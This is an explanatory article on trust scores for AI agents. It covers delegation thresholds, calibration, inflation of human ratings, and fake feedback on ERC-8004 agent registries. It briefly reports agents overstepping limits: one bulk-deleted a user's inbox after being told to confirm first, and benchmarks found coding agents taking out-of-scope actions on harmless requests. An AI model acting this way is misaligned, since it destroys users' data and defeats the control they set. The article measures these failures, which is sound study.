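# Trust Scores for AI Agents: Calibrated Probabilities, Average Ratings and How Each Is Gamed

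## What a trust score for an AI agent is meant to tell its user

A trust score for an AI agent is a published estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed at a defined kind of task, together with the uncertainty of that estimate. An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks for someone, which can involve editing files, running commands, making purchases or updating a database. Most marketplaces already offer an older measure, the rating, which is a mark left by a past customer and is usually shown as an average. Both numbers are meant to help people decide whether to give work to an agent they don't know. Anyone who records the outcomes can use them to check a stated probability, but not an average rating, because it summarizes opinions and doesn't predict outcomes.

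### The parties to the choice

Suppose a software engineer finds a fault in her firm's login service. She can repair it herself or pay one of two coding agents, neither of which she has used before. She is the client, meaning the person, firm or agent that decides whether to hand over a task. Each agent has a provider, who offers it and earns money when someone uses it. The raters are earlier clients who left marks. The issuer is the platform, auditor or service that publishes a score about the agent. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a marketplace takes a commission on every job and also publishes the scores.

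The client can be a person or another AI agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers delegation from a person to an agent, from one agent to another, and from an agent to a person. It distinguishes reputation, which is the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, which is a private threshold that each client sets for the task. An agent with an excellent history can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

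Choices like the engineer's are an ordinary part of commerce in 2026. The software firm monday.com runs Agentalent.ai, where companies post roles and pick agents from profiles. TechRadar's *AI's got Talent* reported that agents undergo capability checks before deployment, but that it was unclear how rigorous the checks are or how performance figures are standardized across types of agent. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) described a network on which software settles small payments and builds lasting reputations with no human involved. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard live since January 2026, provides public registries for agents' identities, feedback and validation.

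Providers give newcomers to these markets little information, at least on safety. According to Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*, researchers at Cambridge and other universities examined 30 agents for their AI Agent Index and found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no third-party testing data for 23.

### The delegation threshold

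How good an agent has to be depends on what the client would otherwise do. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models the decision with three amounts: the value of the finished work to the client, r, the agent's fee, c, and the effort of doing the task herself, e, where c < e < r.

In the model her own attempt always succeeds, so doing the task herself leaves her with r − e. If she delegates, she pays c whatever happens and receives r only if the agent succeeds, which it does with probability p. On average that leaves her with pr − c. Delegation therefore pays better when

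pr − c > r − e, that is, when p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. The fraction (e − c)/r, the saving from delegation divided by the value at stake, is the largest chance of failure the client should accept.

If r is 30, c is 4 and e is 10, in any currency, the engineer is left with 20 when she does the work herself. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten leaves her with 23 on average, and one that succeeds seven times in ten leaves her with 17. The two options are equally good at p = 0.8, since 1 − (10 − 4)/30 = 0.8.

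The threshold depends on the repair's value and the agent's fee. If the same repair were worth 300, with fee and effort unchanged, the threshold would rise to 0.98, and the client would need a score precise enough to tell 97% from 99%. If instead only the fee changed, from 4 to 7, the threshold would be 0.9.

The threshold of 0.8 assumes that the client learns of a failure too late to redo the work but loses only the work and the fee. If the engineer notices a failure at once and can still do the repair herself, she gets the 30 either way, and delegation is worthwhile as soon as p exceeds c/e, which is only 0.4. If she learns of it too late and the failed repair also does 30 worth of damage, the threshold rises to 0.9. An agent with a 60% success rate is therefore worth hiring for some clients but not for others, so an issuer can supply p but cannot decide for the client whether to delegate.

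### Why 4.9 stars does not fit the formula

An average rating cannot replace p. Dividing 4.9 by five gives 0.98, but that is not the share of tasks that succeeded. Two hundred ratings average 4.9 if 180 clients gave five stars and 20 gave four, and all 200 clients may have received working software. They also average 4.9 if 195 clients gave five stars and five gave one. Neither count includes clients who left no rating, and some of the five-star ratings may come from clients who rated the agent on delivery and found the fault a week later.

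A platform could collect both ratings and outcomes and work out how often agents with 4.9 stars succeed at a given kind of task. The client could compare that frequency with 0.8, but the frequency would then be the useful number, rather than the star rating.

Users can make the same mistake with scores from 0 to 100, because they look like percentages. *AgentAudit* (2026) proposes a Composite Trust Score on this scale, a weighted sum of ten component scores for areas such as planning, memory, tool use and security. If the score for security, faithful tool use or execution integrity is 29.9 or below, the total cannot exceed 30. The components can help a developer find the stage at which an agent went wrong. But the default weights have not yet been calibrated empirically, and a composite of 85 does not mean that the agent succeeds at 85 tasks in 100, so an engineer with a threshold of 0.8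 cannot tell from the composite whether the agent meets it.

### Three things called confidence

"90% confidence" in an agent may mean the agent's own forecast for one task, an issuer's estimate for a class of tasks, or how sure the issuer is of that estimate.

Self-reported confidence is the agent's own stated probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at one task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", and defines it as the chance that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a given task, given the information available at that moment. The paper's example is an engineer with much the same problem as the one above. Before any code is written, she asks an agent for the chances of a fix, and it estimates 72%. A second agent, checking halfway through, estimates 78%.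 A reviewer of the finished patch estimates 92%, and a reviewer told to look for bugs estimates 85%. The patch fails. All four agents share one underlying model, so the reviewers are less independent than they look. One failed patch doesn't show that the 92% forecast was wrong, because even if such forecasts are well calibrated, about eight in a hundred of those patches will fail, so judging the forecasts requires many of them, with their outcomes.

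An issuer's probability applies to a class of tasks, and it means little unless the issuer names that class. An agent that repairs web services well may be poor at migrating databases. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) contrasts the usual single score per agent, which treats the agent as equally trustworthy at everything, with a separate score for each of the agent's skills. It also warns against assuming that separate scores must be better. Splitting an agent's record leaves less evidence for each score, since 500 tasks divided among ten skills is only about 50 per skill. *MarketBench* (2026), which studies agents as bidders for work, suggests that a market could judge an agent's bids by combining how well its stated probabilities have matched results, its reputation on similar past tasks and, where verification is possible, how often an outside verifier accepted its output.

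Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of success succeed. The definition applies to both an agent's forecasts and an issuer's scores.

The third meaning concerns how much evidence is behind the score. An issuer may arrive at 0.9 from ten outcomes or from ten thousand. For a single task, this difference does not change the average payoff in the formula above. Because pr − c is linear in p, a success rate that is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0 is worth as much as a rate known to be 0.9. The difference matters when the client delegates a long run of tasks, since a low true rate would affect all of them, or when a bad result would be unacceptable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes organisations in high-stakes fields that refuse to delegate on their average belief alone and demand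 evidence that delegation is safe with high confidence. In its model, such a client compares her limit with a pessimistic bound on the agent's error. She therefore delegates less than she would if she knew the error exactly, and what she learns comes to depend on what she has already delegated.

### Agent A and agent B

In this example, the engineer is choosing between agent A, which has succeeded in 12 of 12 tasks, and agent B, which has succeeded in 470 of 500. All these tasks were repairs of the kind she needs, and someone checked every outcome. Both agents charge a fee of 4.

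The raw success rates are 100% for A and 94% for B. Both are above the 0.8 threshold, and a list sorted by success rate would put A first. But A has completed only 12 tasks. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 0.8 has a 0.8^12, or about 7%, chance of completing 12 tasks in a row, so if a marketplace listed a hundred such agents with 12 tasks each, about seven would have perfect records. An agent with a true rate of 0.94 would complete all 12 nearly half the time, so A's record does not even show that A is better than B.

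Even with 30 failures, B's record is strong evidence that its true success rate is above 0.8. An agent with a true rate of 0.8 would succeed on about 400 of 500 independent tasks, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 20 in either direction, so it would almost never reach 470. This is why the posterior interval, the range that contains an unknown success rate with a stated probability given a prior and the evidence, is wide for A and narrow for B.

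At a 94% success rate, the engineer can expect 24.2 from each task she gives B, compared with 20 if she does the work herself. With A, she might get as much as 26 per task or less than 20. Trying A may be reasonable for a single small repair. For a year's worth of repairs, B is the safer choice on this evidence, unless she can try A on a few of them first.

### Completing the task and staying within limits

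So far "success" has meant that the work got done, but an agent can do the work and still break the client's rules. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent manage her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk.

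An agent can complete a task without staying within its permitted limits, and experiments can measure the two separately. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses, the surrounding software that manages a model's context and tools, on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in all. It scored completion and compliance separately and counted a run as successful only if it passed both. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower than on fully specified tasks, but compliance was 73 points lower. The comparison is harsh on the agents, because the evaluators enforced rules that some of the prompts never stated. But clients often leave rules unstated, and an issuer who recorded only completion would have seen almost no change.

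*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also holds the only copy of some production credentials. All four had completion rates between 70% and 75%. With the same underlying model, Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code took at least one out-of-scope action in 27.7% of runs, compared with 1.1% for OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues. A score earned by a model in one product is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another, and an issuer has to score the agent as the client will use it.

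*ANCHOR* (2026), a test of coding agents in software repositories, found that systems which complete more tasks also tend to meet more of the constraints, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness completed 43.6% of tasks but satisfied every item on the checklist in only 19.0%, so at least 24.6% of its tasks ended in working code with some requirement unmet. Conversely, in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model with the best record of avoiding forbidden actions, at 95.2%, ranked 14th overall. High compliance alone is easy to achieve, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules.

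An issuer could combine both events into one probability, as Huang and colleagues do with their success measure, but a client could not then tell whether the failures were unfinished repairs or deleted credentials. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score for a related reason: an average hides rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. It treats any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead. By the engineer's own figures, Agent B earns her 4.2 more per task than doing the work herself, so a 1% chance of a violation that costs 420 would wipe out the gain.

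## Why average ratings drift upwards without fraud

In early 2007, freelancers on a large online labour market earned an average of 3.74 stars per job. By May 2016 the average was 4.85, and the share of jobs with exactly five stars had risen from 33% to 85%. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) analysed the platform's records for the whole period, along with ratings from four other marketplaces: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site, a rental market for a durable good and a market for services. Averages rose on all five. Fraud is an unlikely explanation on the main platform, because clients there can rate a freelancer only after a paid job. The platform also withholds each party's rating until both have rated or the rating period has ended, so neither can retaliate for a bad rating with another.

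### Happier clients or lower standards

Some of the rise may be deserved. Over nine years a platform can attract better freelancers or improve its search, and clients can learn to describe their jobs more clearly. Rating inflation is the part of a rise that does not come from better work or greater satisfaction. Measuring it requires a second measure of satisfaction that inflates less than the ratings. Filippas and colleagues used the comments that clients write with their ratings.

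They trained a model to predict the number of stars from the words of a comment, using 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter of their data, so its predictions reflected how many stars went with which words at that time. For comments from early 2016, it predicted an average of 4.25 stars, but clients had given 4.86. The quarterly average had risen by 0.90 stars from 3.96, and the comments could account for only 0.29 of that. They estimate that the other 0.61 stars, or 67.7% of the rise, were inflation. Using a second model, trained on 10,555 comments from a later period, they estimated the share at 56.6%.

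*Reputation Inflation* also makes a cruder comparison that needs no model. For exactly the same written sentence, clients gave 0.11 more stars in 2015 than in 2008, which is 52.3% of the overall rise between those years. In the paper's April 2020 revision, for example, work that clients called "terrible" received 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The abstract of the journal version, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation and gives no percentage. These figures are too low if the comments have inflated as well, which seems likely given that one client praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". A cautious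 reading is that lower standards explain at least a third of the rise and perhaps two thirds. A change in who uses the platform does not explain the rise, since averages also rose among first-time clients and first-time freelancers, and on both cheap and expensive jobs.

### Why clients give good marks for bad work

In April 2013 the platform began privately asking clients whether they would hire the freelancer again. Among those who answered "Definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the freelancer at least four stars. Clients who were happy in private almost never gave bad public ratings.

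Filippas and colleagues explain this with a model in which freelancers are either good or weak and jobs either succeed or fail. After each job the client leaves a good or a bad mark. The next client sees the mark and pays the freelancer according to the chance of success it implies, so a bad mark lowers the freelancer's next fee by some amount D. The client gains a benefit b from telling the truth, but a fraction c of the freelancer's loss comes back to her as complaints, lost cooperation or guilt. After a failed job she therefore gives a good mark whenever

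cD ≥ b.

Suppose that half the freelancers succeed in 90% of jobs and the other half in 50%, and that a successful job is worth 1. If every client is honest, 70% of marks are good. A freelancer with a good mark then has a 0.76 chance of succeeding at the next job, and one with a bad mark has a 0.57 chance, so the difference, D, is 0.19. If b is 0.05, every client whose c is above about 0.26 does better by lying and giving a failed job a good mark. Once half of all clients do this, 85% of marks are good, although the freelancers' success rates haven't changed. The chance that a freelancer with a good mark succeeds at the next job falls from 0.76 to 0.72.

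A bad mark still implies 0.57, because in this model only honest clients give one. D therefore shrinks to 0.16, and clients with c just above 0.26 go back to telling the truth. Ratings rise quickly at first and then level off, much as they did on the labour market, where almost half of the rise came in 2007. The level they reach depends on b and c. Filippas and colleagues think b is probably close to zero, in which case nearly everyone ends up giving good marks.

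They also describe a ratchet. As more freelancers receive five stars, the average rises, and future clients start to read four stars as a warning. A four-star rating then leads to less work for the freelancer, so a client who would once have given four stars gives five, which raises the average again. They note that on Uber and Lyft, anything below five stars already counts as bad. Their formal model cannot produce this ratchet because it has only two marks, and the penalty for a bad mark falls over time. The model does cover clients' reluctance to harm freelancers, but the claim that formerly good marks turn into bad ones is a plausible hypothesis about scales with more levels.

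### When private marks became public

From June 2014, the private question used a numeric scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months, the average private mark fell, while the average public mark for the same jobs rose slightly. In March 2015, the platform announced that it would publish each freelancer's average private mark. It updated the average only after five new marks, so that freelancers could not tell which client had given which mark.

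Private marks began to rise immediately after this change and continued to rise by about 0.011 points a month, while the scores predicted from the comments hardly moved. At that rate the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years, although Filippas and colleagues expect the rise to slow before then. Fear of retaliation alone should not have caused much of a rise, because clients remained anonymous. The 2020 revision concludes that clients mainly want to avoid harming the freelancer. The average effect was small, at about 0.13 points, and there was no control group because the platform made the change for everyone at the same time. Still, the timing fits the model well, since clients were candid in private until their marks had consequences.

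### Clients who leave no mark

An unhappy client can also avoid harming a freelancer by not rating at all. The 2017 version found that clients who gave bad private marks were far more likely to leave no public mark. Because failures are more likely than successes to be missing from the public marks, the average of those marks will be too high even if every one of them is honest.

Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied this problem on eBay, where the median seller had a score of 100% positive. The percentage on a seller's profile is the number of positive ratings divided by the total number of ratings. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* describes their remedy, an "effective percent positive" that divides positive ratings by all sales, so sales without a rating lower the score.

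How much this matters depends on how often people rate. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fits a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and estimates that buyers rate about 74% of good experiences but only 7.5% of bad ones. These figures leave aside a further effect of surprise. Suppose that the clients of two AI agents, C and D, rate good and bad experiences at these rates, and that each agent does 1,000 jobs.

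| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jobs | 950 | 800 |
| Positive marks | 703 | 592 |
| Negative marks | 4 | 15 |
| No mark | 293 | 393 |
| Percent positive | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Effective percent positive | 70.3% | 59.2% |

D fails four times as often as C, yet their profiles differ by only two percentage points. Their effective percentages differ by eleven. D's effective percentage, 59.2%, still understates its success rate, because many satisfied clients also stay silent. An issuer that knew that 74% of satisfied clients leave a rating could divide 0.592 by 0.74 and recover the true rate of 0.8, but to learn that number it would have to check the outcomes of some unrated jobs. And if D's clients left fewer ratings than C's because they were busier, the effective percentage would penalize D for it.

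Ratings can drift upwards just because buyers rate a smaller share of their bad experiences. In Hui and colleagues' model, buyers are more likely to leave a rating when a sale changes their opinion of the seller. Their estimates imply that buyers rate about 19% of bad experiences on a new seller's first sale, but only 7.5% once they are convinced that the seller is good. The share of good experiences they rate hardly changes, falling from 77% to 74%. The positive share of a good seller's new ratings therefore rises from about 97% to almost 99%, even though neither the service nor anyone's standards have changed.

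### Changing the words on the scale

If five stars has come to mean "acceptable", more explicit labels might restore some of the lost distinctions. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) analysed a 90-day randomised test of this idea, run in summer 2018 on the same labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied. The platform added an optional private question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions of the question. One group rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Another chose from six labels, ranging from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!". Other groups compared the freelancer with people they had hired before, on a scale whose highest option was "Best Freelancer I've Hired".

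On the numeric scale, 80.6% of answers were the top mark, compared with at most 35.8% on any of the verbal scales. Garg and Johari's explanation is that a client doesn't feel dishonest giving five stars for mediocre work, since everyone does it, but calling a mediocre freelancer the best she has ever hired is plainly untrue. In the model above, the verbal labels raise b.

The verbal marks were also more informative. Clients almost never rehired a freelancer they had rated below 5 on the numeric scale, so that scale worked more or less as a pass or fail. A freelancer with the top mark on the comparison scale was 1.56 times as likely as average to be rehired by the same client, compared with 1.18 times for the top numeric mark. The paper gives this gain as 30.8% in one place and 31.8% in another.

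Some clients in the comparison group also read that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, but this made no significant difference to their marks. This result fits less well with the idea that clients lie to protect freelancers. These clients may not have believed the statement, or may have already assumed it because the question appeared among the private ones. Habit may also matter more than guilt now, since clients gave inflated answers to the new numeric question as soon as it appeared.

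Average marks on the verbal scales did not rise noticeably during the 90 days. But among clients who submitted at least ten ratings, marks rose slowly, by perhaps a full point over 100 ratings. Garg and Johari warn that norms could shift back towards inflation over a longer period; the star ratings rose over nine years.

### What an inflated scale can still do

The best evidence in favour of ratings also comes from Hui and colleagues. In simulations using their fitted model, buyers could tell good sellers from weaker ones with 95.17% accuracy after 25 sales, when a seller had about 17 ratings. Calling every new seller good would have been right 69% of the time. So biased ratings can be very informative to someone who understands the bias.

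Several of the model's assumptions make this easier than it would be in practice. Buyers know which sales went unrated and interpret each missing rating correctly. They may stay silent after a bad experience, but they never give it a good mark, whereas many clients on the labour market did. The two types of seller also have very different success rates, 88% and 49%, which Hui and colleagues took from a survey of 1,000 online shoppers. If a client instead had to separate agents that succeed 85% of the time from equally common agents that succeed 75% of the time, checking the outcomes of 25 jobs per agent would be enough to classify only about 73% of them correctly.

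Inflation leaves the ranking intact if every seller's average rises and the gaps between them shrink in proportion. It does harm when sellers of different quality all reach the maximum of five stars. After 50 jobs each, there is a 39% chance that neither agent C nor agent D has a negative mark, in which case both profiles will show 100%. On the labour market, the share of the variation in marks unrelated to which freelancer did the work rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016, according to Filippas and colleagues, who assume that the spread of quality among freelancers stayed the same.

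Strict raters' marks seem to preserve more of the ranking from better to worse. *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) found that Yelp users who usually give low marks are better than generous users at predicting which restaurants will reach 4.5 stars or more. Generous users give five stars to almost everything, so their marks do little to distinguish one restaurant from another. However, the study tests predictions against Yelp's own average, which is only a proxy for quality.

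Even from a perfect ranking, the engineer with the login fault could not tell whether either agent passes her threshold, because the order would be the same whether their success rates were 95% and 80% or 60% and 40%.

### When the rater is software

The studies above all concern human raters. Some of the causes they identify, though not all, should weaken when the client is an AI agent, and guilt is the most likely to disappear. Filippas and colleagues expect no inflation where a bad rating harms nobody the rater cares about, and they note that ratings of products such as films have lower averages and a wider spread. Even a human client may think of an AI agent as a product. But they also cite work by Proserpio and Zervas showing that bad hotel reviews became rarer once hotels began replying to them, so a provider that replies to its critics might make clients somewhat reluctant to leave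 bad ratings again.

Software could also inflate ratings without feeling guilty about giving low ones. A language model that has learned from human reviews may simply copy the convention that acceptable work gets five stars. Firms would still have a commercial reason to avoid harsh ratings if a provider could refuse them service or raise its price in response. The ratchet would also persist, because it depends on how people and programs read ratings. If purchasing agents ignore every provider below 4.8 stars, a four-star rating does serious harm whether a person or a program gives it.

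Missing ratings should be easier to fix, because a firm can instruct its agent to rate every job. But a run that crashes may never reach the rating step, so failures would again be the jobs most likely to go unrated. An agent may also give five stars to faulty work because it didn't notice the faults, which is a different problem from leniency and could be just as common. To measure these effects, an issuer would have to compare software clients' ratings with independently checked outcomes, and repeat the comparison over time.

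## How ratings are bought, faked and transferred

On the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, clients could rate a freelancer only after a paid job, so a fake rating required at least a sham job. Under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registries of agents, anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it without having hired it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the median cost of a rating at between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. Because every rating is public, ERC-8004 also provides unusually good data on how people fake AI agents' reputations.

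### How ERC-8004 records and averages feedback

The standard describes three smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. The token can link to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback. The Validation Registry lets an agent's owner ask a validator to check the agent's work, for instance by running the job again, and stores the result as a number from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry in operation on the main networks up to May 2026, so clients had only the feedback.

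To rate an agent, an account sends the agent's number and a value to the Reputation Registry. According to QuickNode (2026), a firm that runs a website for browsing the registries, the account also states how many decimal places the value has, so 9975 with two decimals means 99.75. It can also link to a longer document and add tags that name what the value measures. On 2 May 2026, for example, an account gave agent 2290 on Base, one of the cheaper blockchains, a 95 with the tag "quality". The comment on QuickNode's page for this rating, *Feedback #1* (2026), calls the agent one of the strongest of its kind on the registry but mentions no particular job.

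ERC-8004 has no official score for an agent, because each client chooses whose ratings to count. To get a summary of an agent's feedback, a client must list the raters' accounts, and she can restrict the summary to one tag. The contract then returns the mean of those ratings, excluding any that the raters have withdrawn. She can get an unfiltered average by listing every account that ever rated the agent, but ERC-8004, a draft on Ethereum's website, advises against this because unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities to pass as many independent raters. The draft leaves complex scoring to others and expects services to emerge that assess the raters themselves.

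QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* computes one such score, counting only ratings from 0 to 100 that have approved tags, such as "quality" and "trust". These rules remove the most obviously invalid ratings, but "responseTime" is also an approved tag. If raters enter response times in milliseconds, an agent that takes 90 milliseconds will score higher than one that takes 20.

### The arithmetic of moving a mean

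Suppose that an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and that v is the highest rating anyone can give. The provider wants to raise the mean to a target t, perhaps because clients ignore agents below 90. After k fake ratings of v, the mean is (nm + kv)/(n + k). It reaches the target when

k ≥ n(t − m)/(v − t),

with k rounded up to a whole number. For an agent with 12 ratings that average 88, a target of 90 and a cap of 100, the right-hand side is 12 × 2/10 = 2.4, so the provider needs three fake ratings. They raise the mean to 90.4.

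The number of fake ratings needed to reach a target average grows in proportion to the number of existing ratings. An agent with 1,200 ratings averaging 88 would need 240 fake ratings of 100 to reach 90. The number needed also grows quickly as the target approaches the cap of 100. With 12 ratings averaging 88, reaching 95 takes 17 fakes, and reaching 99 takes 132.

If rating values have no cap, one rating of (n + 1)t − nm is enough to move the mean of n ratings from m to t. In the first example, that rating is 13 × 90 − 12 × 88 = 114. The ERC-8004 contract accepts values from −10^38 to 10^38. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and they calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero.

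QuickNode's range filter would discard a rating of 114 or −155,000, but it would accept three fake ratings of 100. The provider could submit all three from one account, because the contract lets an account rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found one account that had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A provider needs multiple accounts only if clients count distinct raters, and new accounts cost very little. A Bayesian score computed from the same records would also count the fake ratings as evidence.

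### Four conditions for a trust signal

Xiong and colleagues collected data on 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026. Some figures changed between versions of the paper, and those given here are from the third. Most registrations are placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service.

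Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average must meet before clients can use it as a trust signal. All the ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A minority of hostile raters must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must come from a real and verifiable interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it can earn. The unfiltered average fails all four, though this is a severe test because the standard doesn't recommend that average. But they argue that the recommended alternatives don't work yet either, because the services meant to assess raters have not emerged and the tags have no fixed meaning.

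Raters use different scales. On BNB Smart Chain, ratings tagged "personality" run from 65 to 95. On Base, all 957 ratings tagged "miner-vouch" are 1 and all 2,946 tagged "trade" are 0, apparently because raters used them to mean yes and no. Another 764 ratings on Base are above 100, and 730 of these record revenue. Filtering by a single tag doesn't always solve the problem. Half of the 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum are 4 or lower, but a quarter are 86 or higher, which suggests that some raters marked out of 5 and others out of 100. The standard is flexible by design, so that developers can record anything from uptime to trading yields, but a client who averages all the ratings gets a number with no unit.

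Almost no rating comes with evidence that the rater used the agent. The share of ratings with neither a declared payment nor a link to a task was 98.7% on Ethereum, 100% on BNB Smart Chain and 99.3% on Base. Honest raters may not have bothered to add evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for transfers of the digital dollar USDC in the form used by x402, a payment protocol for software. Only 6.2% of raters had ever made such a transfer to anyone, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The other raters may still have used the agents, since they could have paid from another account or by another method, or used a free service.

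A breakdown of the rated agents by quality supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on how anyone pays. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no registration file at the end of the study, so the registry offered no description of them and no address for reaching them. A few may have had clients who found them elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that thousands did.

The median agent needed only one top rating to cross a threshold of 90. Agents had few ratings to outweigh, with averages of 2.0 per rated agent on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. One rating costs a median of $0.0027 on Base, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. That ratio is large mainly because a rating costs almost nothing. The $0.70 is a small sum, and the agent had already earned it, whereas a manipulator gains only the extra work that a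 better score brings. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether the scores affected anyone's choice of agent. But at these prices, cost alone will not deter manipulation if these markets grow. Even an agent with 500 ratings averaging 86 would need only 200 fake ratings to reach 90, which would cost about $0.54 on Base or $11 on Ethereum.

### Is shared funding evidence of a Sybil attack?

A new blockchain account needs currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's first funds back through earlier accounts and treated raters whose funds came from the same source as one group, even across blockchains. They then recomputed the agents' scores without the flagged raters.

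| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the flagged raters as showing "coordinated Sybil behavior". Its methods section refers to a "candidate coordinated campaign", and *AgentValve* (2026) uses that wording when it cites the results. The more cautious wording is better because shared funding can have innocent causes. Two strangers who buy their first currency at the same exchange may both receive it from one of the exchange's accounts. An employer may fund its staff, and a marketplace may give each new user a little currency.

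Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as first funders, reasoning that these are often shared infrastructure. They do not exclude ordinary accounts that belong to exchanges, and the paper does not discuss exchanges or other innocent funders. Tracing the funds through several steps adds to the problem, since a rater who got her first currency from a friend can be grouped with everyone else who used the friend's exchange. The method can also miss a real attack if a provider pays strangers for good ratings, because their separate accounts have no common funder.

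The ratings with declared payments offer a partial check on the method. On Base, 713 of these 770 ratings (92.6%) came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment does not indicate whether a rating is genuine, because a rater can enter anything in that field. But they also report that 669 of these ratings carry a payment number that matches a real transfer, in all but one case to the escrow account of a single marketplace. Since only 57 of the 770 ratings came from unflagged raters, at least 612 of the 669 came from flagged ones. Some of these flagged raters may be providers who hired themselves, or raters who copied the number of someone else's payment. They could equally be genuine clients whose accounts received their first funds from the same place.

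The raters' uniform behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding, because a shared exchange could explain the funding but not the behaviour. On Ethereum, nine accounts with one funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 88.9% of those ratings were 100. On Base, 80 accounts each gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. One operator had funded all 80 through a smart contract. The main rule for linking accounts by funder excludes contracts, so it would not have linked these accounts by that payment. Xiong and colleagues found the group by tracing the contract's payments back to the operator.

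Automated ratings, however, are not necessarily fraudulent. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback there. Exactly 70 was the score in 73.2% of those ratings, and a provider trying to buy a good reputation is unlikely to pay for 70s. The accounts may have belonged to a testing programme or to a service filling the registry with data. Either way, they are not independent clients, so counting them as 20 separate opinions would be misleading.

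The effect of removing flagged ratings also varies by chain. Among agents that still had other feedback, the median score fell by 11.0 points on Ethereum, rose by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base. Only the Ethereum result looks like inflation. On Ethereum, 81% of agents with a valid file and a declared service had at least one flagged rating, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that attackers favour the agents clients are most likely to choose. These agents may instead attract more raters of every kind, which would also make a flagged rating more likely.

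A separate study of the registry, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined about 34,000 agents on Ethereum from 29 January to 9 June 2026 and found that 95.19% had no feedback from any client. This agrees with Xiong and colleagues' data, in which 4.8% of agents on Ethereum had a rating. Nearly nine in ten of the agents with feedback in OB-David's study had it from a single account, so they would have no genuine feedback if that account were fake.

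OB-David did not try to identify Sybils, so the study cannot confirm or refute the flagged shares. OB-David found that agents rarely rate one another and that most feedback comes from ordinary accounts, and took this as a sign that people still do most of the rating. But a program can operate an ordinary account as easily as a person can, and the uniform behaviour in Xiong and colleagues' data suggests that many programs do. OB-David also found that more active agents had higher adjusted reputations, but cautioned that this is probably because they had more opportunities to receive feedback. In the discussion under the study, OB-David noted that high fees make Ethereum unrepresentative and that much of what agents do is not recorded on any blockchain.

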